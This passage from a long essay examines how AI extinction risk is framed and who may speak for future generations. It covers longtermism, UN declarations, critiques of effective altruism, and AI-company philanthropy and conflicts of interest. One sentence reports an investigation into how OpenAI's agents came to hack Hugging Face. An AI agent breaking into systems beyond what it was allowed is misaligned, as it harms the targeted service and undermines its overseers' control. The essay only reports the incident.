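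The statement's signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the leading AI companies, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice fears about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared them. They succeeded, and Salon (2023) noted that the statement made headlines around the world.

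In the statement, "global" describes both the scope of the risk and who should prioritize it. Extinction is global in scope because it would kill everyone. Whether everyone should make it a priority depends on how likely it is, how far effort would reduce the risk and what else that effort could achieve. A giant asteroid impact would also be global in scope, but the chance in any century is so low that few people want to spend much on it. Computer scientists know more than most people about what AI may be able to do, but that knowledge isn't enough to determine how a health minister in a poor country should rank AI against malaria.

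The statement compares AI only with pandemics and nuclear war, and does not mention poverty or climate change. It also leaves open how AI should rank against those two dangers, how much anyone should spend, and whether extinction is bad because of the people it would kill or the people it would prevent from being born. A longtermist and a parent worried only about their own children could both sign it. This made a broad coalition possible, but the signatures therefore do not support any particular budget, especially one that relies on 10^24 future lives.

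In the press release, the organisers went further and said the coalition was "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. A list of names cannot establish that, although it is good evidence that the worry is respectable. As evidence of public support, the organisers cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, and Coleman and colleagues found that they give extinction risk a low priority when ranking it against other issues.

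### Future generations at the United Nations

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, which governments adopted at a summit in September 2024, defines future generations as all those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet".

Longtermists also count people who may never exist. The governments' definition assumes that somebody will inherit the Earth, so the question is what state it will be in. If humanity dies out, nobody fits the definition, so extinction harms no one in the group. The definition also leaves out people who settle other planets, and digital minds do not fit easily into it. Those two groups account for almost all of the largest estimates.

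The problems listed in the declaration match this subject. Governments pledge to end poverty and hunger, reduce inequality, protect the climate, narrow digital divides, combat racism and achieve gender equality. They mention neither extinction nor AI, and come closest in general promises to limit the risks of new technologies and prepare for global shocks. The idea of extinction risk was available, because another United Nations paper, which cites a preparatory document for the declaration, warns about poor management of "extinction-level threats".

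In the declaration, governments acknowledge that a strong foundation for peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law is "the most effective way" to protect future generations. They give no figures and do not compare it with alternatives, so an effective altruist would rightly ask for evidence. They also expect the eradication of poverty to give future generations a more prosperous start. On this view, helping the poor now is one way of helping future people, and a donor need not choose between them. Singer made much the same argument when he urged effective altruists to return to fighting poverty.

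Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations on the declaration (Tilbury, 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*). A text that so many governments must accept tends to repeat what they have already promised, so the declaration does not show that they considered extinction and found it unimportant. But a donor cannot cite the declaration as support for AI safety grants merely because both concern "future generations".

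Other bodies connect humanity with other problems. In September 2026 the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that works with China, said the group represents two-thirds of "all humanity". Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) calls for an economic order that will eradicate poverty and raise living standards in the global South.

### Whose world is ending?

The word "humanity" can also hide differences among people alive today. *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (Mitchell and Chaudhury, 2020) asks whose world writers mean when they warn that the world may end. It examines popular and academic work on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological collapse, and concludes that the underlying aim of this work is "securing white futures". It contrasts this aim with futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour have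 imagined.

Part of the objection is historical. Colonisation killed most members of many Indigenous peoples and destroyed much of their way of life, so for their descendants the end of the world has already happened. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods criticise Bostrom for dating human-made existential risk from 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that people can regard the present danger as unprecedented only by keeping past genocides at a distance, and that doing so also devalues what survivors learned.

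Bostrom's date is defensible if it marks when people first became able to kill everyone, since no colonial army could have done that. But the critics are right that ranking disasters by whether they threaten the whole species makes the destruction of one people count for very little. They also point out that communities that have lived through the collapse of their own societies may know something about recovery that extinction researchers could use.

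The charge about motives is much weaker, as one of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples shows. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson proposed building underground refuges to protect humanity from extinction. A hundred survivors could not run an industrial society and might have to start again by hunting and gathering, so he suggested that it might make sense to stock a refuge "with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would have to be disciplined enough to wait until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this to mean imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that white society could return.

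In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire these people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He adds that repopulating the world from people of colour would be a strange way to promote whiteness. This is the natural reading of his proposal, since "disciplined" refers to the patience the residents would need, not to guards. A milder criticism still applies. In the passage, Hanson values hunter-gatherers for skills that would help humanity return to farming and eventually industry, but he does not ask whether they would want that. He assumes that recovery means getting back to something like his own society, and others might define it differently.

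The objection therefore seems to have most force when some people survive, because people who disagree about what a good civilisation is will then disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has happened. Some would see a planet of small farming communities that never industrialised again as a tragedy, and others as a good future. If every human being dies, the question "whose world?" has a simple answer, because every people's world ends, including the worlds of those who survived colonisation. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what might kill everyone, mostly avoids the dispute by concentrating on extinction scenarios. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, finds a similar assumption in talk of "securing" humanity, which makes protection sound obviously good and can include a preference for keeping the existing order.

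### What a framing can change

Whether a hazard is lethal doesn't depend on who names it or why. When Dalton moved malaria into the same group as neglected diseases, the change affected where donors sent their money, but not how deadly any parasite was. An AI system that would seize control and kill everyone would do so even if the first people to warn about it were rich, white and mistaken about population ethics. If no such system is possible, that remains true however many people sign a warning.

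The choice of framing ranks the problems with AI, and that ranking affects which work gets funded. Once a foundation treats extinction as the main problem, it sets aside a budget, advertises jobs and pays for university centres, and some of the people in those jobs go on to advise the foundation. Journalists looking for an expert on the dangers of AI will find someone who studies extinction. There may be no equivalent expert on what happens to a poor country's tax revenue when its call centres close, because until recently almost nobody funded that work. A critic can object to all of this while accepting that the risk of extinction is real, so showing that the risk is real does not answer the objection.

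Unlike an asteroid, AI is being built by people, and what they believe about it affects what they build, as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic showed. So the way people frame the hazard can make it larger or smaller. Funders therefore have a reason to check both whether their warnings are true and what those warnings lead people to do.

The effect of a framing also depends on the political support and money behind it. World leaders have endorsed the United Nations' account of what future generations need, while no electorate or parliament has approved Coefficient Giving's. But the UN declaration came with little money, and Tilbury reports that in August 2026 the UN still had no special envoy for future generations, although its Secretary-General had proposed the post before governments signed the declaration. That same month, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to work on the problem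 as it defines it.

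## Who may speak for humanity and its future members

The United Nations and Coefficient Giving both describe what future generations need, and nobody in those generations can correct them. Elected representatives have authority because voters chose them and can remove them, but people born in 2400 can't choose or remove anyone alive now. Guardians also act for people who did not choose them, but a court can check how a guardian spends a baby's inheritance, and the child can sue as an adult.

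The risk of extinction complicates the problem, because the representative's work helps determine whether the people represented will ever exist. If the work fails, no one will be left to object. If humanity survives, its descendants will probably be glad even if the work contributed nothing or placed far too great a burden on people in our century, so their gratitude would be poor evidence that the representative acted well. They would also disagree with one another, since a digital mind near a distant star would want different things from us than a farmer on Earth.

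MacAskill, who brought longtermism to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), has called future people the true "silent majority". They can't vote, lobby or march, so politicians have little reason to think about them. He sees longtermism as continuing the work of movements for civil rights and women's suffrage. Future people do lack political power, as the people in those movements did, but unlike women during the suffrage campaign, they can't speak for themselves or disagree with those who speak for them.

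The word "majority" also needs care. If 10^14 people are still to come, they outnumber the living by 12,500 to one, so anyone who could vote on their behalf would win every election and in effect be a dictator. MacAskill asks only that living people give future people fair consideration. A spokesperson who asks for this is an advocate, who must persuade others and may fail. But a foundation with a billion dollars to spend can act on its own case without persuading anyone.

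### Why foundations might suit the task

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that this independence can be useful. Companies go bankrupt and politicians lose elections if they produce nothing for thirty years, but an endowed foundation needs neither customers nor votes. It can therefore fund what Reich calls "discovery", innovations that take a long time to develop. *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a response to Reich in Boston Review, supports his argument with examples of legislatures favouring the present, such as stopgap budgets and attempts to boost the economy before an election.

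In Quartz's *Philanthropists don't deserve our gratitude, says a Stanford ethicist*, Reich describes big philanthropy as an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, he calls foundations "plutocratic" and asks whether they can still serve democratic ends. Discovery is part of his answer because it can inform democratic decisions. Andrew Carnegie, for example, paid for library buildings on condition that towns covered the running costs, so each town could refuse the offer.

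Some AI safety work fits this pattern. A foundation can pay for a way of monitoring AI systems, and governments can test it and decide whether to require it. But Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms the field worries about may appear only in the future, which limits what funders can learn about their strategies. Voters have the same difficulty, because they can't see whether a grant has made extinction less likely in the way they can see whether a library is full. Reich's argument therefore supports paying for research and testing much better than it supports letting a funder's estimate of the risk decide policy.

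Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* disputes the claim that foundations answer to no one. US federal judges are appointed for life, yet informal pressures still constrain them, and the same may be true of foundations. Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme after people mistook it for an opponent of technology, but said it would keep choosing grants in the same way. This sort of pressure also depends on being able to embarrass a foundation, which future people cannot do.

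### The democratic objections

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that good results are not enough to justify philanthropy. Donors can wrong people by taking control of matters that citizens should settle together as equals, and can wrong the people they help by overriding their judgement. If a billionaire rescues a town's schools on condition that he chooses the curriculum, the parents have lost a say in their children's education, even if the curriculum is excellent.

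A donor cannot avoid the second of these with future people, who do not yet have a judgement to consult. The first is the more serious problem for AI safety, and its victims are people alive today. A foundation that builds up a research field and pays for policy work influences the rules that billions of people will live under, and most of them have never heard of the foundation.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp also argue, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), that the main ideas in the study of existential risk come from a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism. Few people hold these beliefs, but those who do have money and influence, so a small and unusual group has been defining a danger that concerns everyone. Cremer and Kemp also worry that people who believe humanity's whole future is at stake may support dangerous emergency measures.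 They want researchers to study extinction separately from techno-utopian ideas and to give a much wider range of people a say in judging the risks.

The movement is demographically narrow. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left, with an average age of 32. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. This narrowness doesn't make the danger less real, but it does make the group a poor authority on what humanity's "potential" consists of. Existential risk, unlike extinction risk, can't be defined without some view of that potential.

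In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask who should make sacrifices for the future, when, and who gets to decide. They imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, ordering universities to study how to track them and seizing factories to make missile parts. Everyone would reject this, and nearly everyone would also reject spending nothing. The right amount is somewhere in between, but Kaspersen and Wallach think it isn't obvious where.

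An expected value calculation gives an answer only after somebody has chosen how much future people count, and that choice is in dispute. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend on future generations only what citizens would willingly pay. Their proposal answers this objection better than any calculation with 10^14 lives, but it doesn't limit what a private donor spends.

### Filling a gap

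Defenders reply that if philanthropists withdrew, AI companies would make the same decisions with fewer people watching, and voters would gain no power. Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient Giving with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, has said that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful and no comparable incentive to make it safe, according to Observer. Governments could create that incentive, but in 2015, when the foundation began funding this work, hardly any were trying.

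This reply is good because the democratic objection applies more strongly to the companies than to their critics. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* complains that "no one voted for" the attempt to build AI that could replace human workers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and told CBS he would favour some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. Anthropic has also asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives its model Claude. As the article notes, the company decided what to do with their answers and did not ask them whether anyone should build the technology.

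But the gap a funder fills may close. Once a government sets up a competent agency to test AI models, a private group doing the same job can no longer claim that nobody else will do it, though it may still be useful as a check on the agency.

Defenders can also point to polls in which most respondents share the movement's concern, whatever the makeup of its membership. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Nolan and Forlini report a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

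Coleman and colleagues found that Americans rank extinction risk below issues such as healthcare and poverty, so the polls don't show that the public shares the priorities of AI safety donors. People who tell a pollster that they fear for human survival are probably thinking of themselves and their families, and they haven't authorised anyone to spend money for people in the year 3000. Widespread concern is a good reason for a government to act, but it doesn't give private donors a mandate.

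### Money from the companies

The donors may soon change. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees give to charity. The table compares these sums with the total Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

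| Source | Approximate size | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Founders may change their minds |
| Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion (5% of $1.5 trillion) | Split between charities and direct payments to people |
| Gifts from 5,300 employees | Unknown | Many cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Coefficient Giving since 2014 | Over $8 billion | None, since this is past giving |

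Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), which used an earlier, lower share price, reports that, under the company's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable and the recipients are unspecified. Amodei said he pledged mainly because of the danger of extreme inequality. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. Still, if a tenth of the founders' money went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expected to spend in 2026.

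Giving away most of their shares would not end the founders' power over the company. Together they control 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes on most matters, although a separate trust appoints most of the board. Each founder shares in that control as long as he or she keeps at least 2 per cent of the shares held at the offering. A founder could give away the other 98 per cent, still help direct one of the most powerful AI companies, and also decide which outside researchers have the money to study it. Saunders-Hastings's objection would apply to this arrangement even if every grant were wise.

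The conflict of interest can arise even without greed. Suppose a charitable fund holds $10 billion of an AI company's shares and plans to spend all of it on safety. A campaign for a long pause in AI development might halve the share price, leaving the fund with $5 billion less for grants. Its managers would then have an unselfish reason to oppose the pause.

That reason is weak on the figures used so far. If $1 billion of grants lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, then losing $5 billion means missing a reduction of 0.005 percentage points. A pause that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would outweigh that loss twenty times over. But nobody can measure how much a pause would lower the risk, and people are most likely to favour the answer that protects their budget when they make uncertain judgements like this one.

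Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the non-profit still holds the shares, its ability to make grants depends on the company's value. It could remove that link by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of assets. Evaluators could likewise refuse money from employees of the companies whose models they test.

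Dependence on AI shares is also a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's largest donors are heavily exposed. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because it would probably happen in a world where AI was advancing slowly and safety funding was less urgent. The collapse of FTX in 2022 is a reason not to rely on that argument.

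### Is the movement too close to restrain the industry?

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to stop the industry. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. The evidence that effective altruists want AI to replace humanity is thin, but their ties to AI companies are much easier to establish.

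Karnofsky's job at Anthropic and his marriage to its president are not the only ties between the company and effective altruism. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) traces Amodei's interest in the movement to 2008 and cites a blog post he wrote for GiveWell in 2010, comparing a tuberculosis charity with a vaccine charity for a $10,000 donation. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, though he told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he was very sympathetic to much of the movement. Staff also move between Anthropic and effective altruist organisations. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, he published his reasons, speaking only for himself, but first showed the post to communications staff at both organisations.

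Ties like these could soften criticism without anyone intending it. People hesitate to call a friend's work reckless, and a researcher who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be polite about it. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* adds that the movement's ideas give rich people a moral excuse for becoming richer, though it says this isn't true of everyone in the movement.

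The ties did not, however, stop people in the field from criticizing AI companies in 2026. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of AI safety leaders published a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* names Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and Dan Hendrycks among the signatories. In August, METR and Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, published a 91-page investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. In October, METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate.

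This record counts against Williams only up to a point. Hendrycks is one of the movement's fiercest critics, so his signature is weak evidence of what effective altruists will do. Investigating companies is also different from trying to stop them. Many effective altruists do not want to stop AI development, because they think that careful developers can make it safe or that less careful ones would take over. Williams would attribute this view to their closeness to the companies, while they would call it a judgement about strategy, and their friendships don't settle who is right. The movement has shown that it can embarrass AI companies, but it is still unknown whether donors whose money comes from AI shares will pay for campaigns that would make those shares worth much less.

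### The opposite charge from Washington

The Trump administration thinks effective altruism restrains the AI industry too much. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that organisations linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. Khaleej Times reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families".

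The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* gives the most detailed version of the charge. It alleges a premeditated effort to win support for a government-imposed slowdown by using three events of 2026: the Hugging Face hack, the letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Its evidence is mostly jobs, donations and shared funders. For example, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and one of Guidelight's leaders had worked for a funder close to effective altruism and had held an account on the movement's online forum since 2015.

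The article shows that many of the people campaigning for a slowdown know one another and get money from the same few donors. Voters are entitled to that information, but it does not show that the danger is exaggerated. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack themselves, and campaigners of every kind are quick to use an event that supports their case. Elected politicians would still have to pass any law the campaigners ask for.

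The administration has its own interests. Nolan and Forlini write that it wants to avoid regulation because it fears losing ground to China and unsettling a stock market that AI companies have driven up. They also report that public feeling against AI seems to have grown since the attacks began.

In 2022, Kaspersen and Wallach feared nearly the reverse of what Sacks alleges. They imagined a billionaire paying thinkers to talk about extinction so that governments would neglect AI's present harms and leave profits alone. By 2026, people who feared extinction were among the loudest advocates of regulation. The older suspicion could still be partly true, because a rich company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But critics who say the warnings are a way to escape regulation and critics who say they are a way to obtain it cannot both be right about the main effect.

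The movement's leaders have mostly responded to criticism by explaining their views. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith. He said that effective altruism is more than AI safety and that global health has received much more money for many years. His account of past funding is fair, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to spend about as much on AI safety as it had committed to GiveWell.

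Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. A movement without a leader is hard to capture but also hard to hold to account. If its warnings turn out to be badly wrong, the public and even its own members have nobody to vote out.

### Public bodies that speak for the future

Some countries have given a public official the task of speaking for people not yet born. Wales created a commissioner for this through its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why.

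The best-known test was a plan for a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. A planning inspector supported it after a long public inquiry, but in 2019 the Welsh First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the damage to wetlands. Howe had helped to make the case against the road, but Drakeford thought the cost alone was reason enough to refuse, so he might have rejected it without her. In the same year a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure challenge it under the Act, finding the Act's duties too general to enforce in that way.

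Bodies with more power have not lasted as long. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 that could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills. Some members of parliament resented the interference, and parliament did not appoint another commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in environmental cases. From 2012, a new law moved the post into the general ombudsman's office and reduced its powers. Living voters and their representatives can always take back the authority they give such bodies. Reich values foundations because they do not face this danger, but that independence is also the democratic objection to them.

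These offices deal mainly with the environment, public services and planning, and a Welsh commissioner has no authority over an AI company in California. For AI, asking ordinary citizens may be more promising. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that manifestos from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and people who stress present harms all treat AI's path as more or less fixed. It recommends that governments instead let people with different stakes in AI deliberate about its effects and revise priorities as evidence comes in.

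Advocates can represent future people in such discussions. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had small groups choose between taking more money now and leaving more for the groups that came after them. Without an advocate, 28 per cent of groups left more, compared with 60 per cent when one member was assigned to speak for later generations. The stakes were small and the later groups were real people who would soon arrive, so the result may not apply to people who might never exist. But it suggests that an advocate with no special powers can change what a group decides.

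Private donors can pay for this kind of deliberation without controlling it. In 2020 Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by House of Commons committees, brought together 108 people chosen by lottery to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions. Two foundations covered most of the cost, which was about £520,000. Members supported a tax that rises the more a person flies, but the government did not adopt it. Donors who fear extinction could fund an assembly on AI in the same way, provided they accepted in advance that its members might hear the whole argument and still put jobs or healthcare first.
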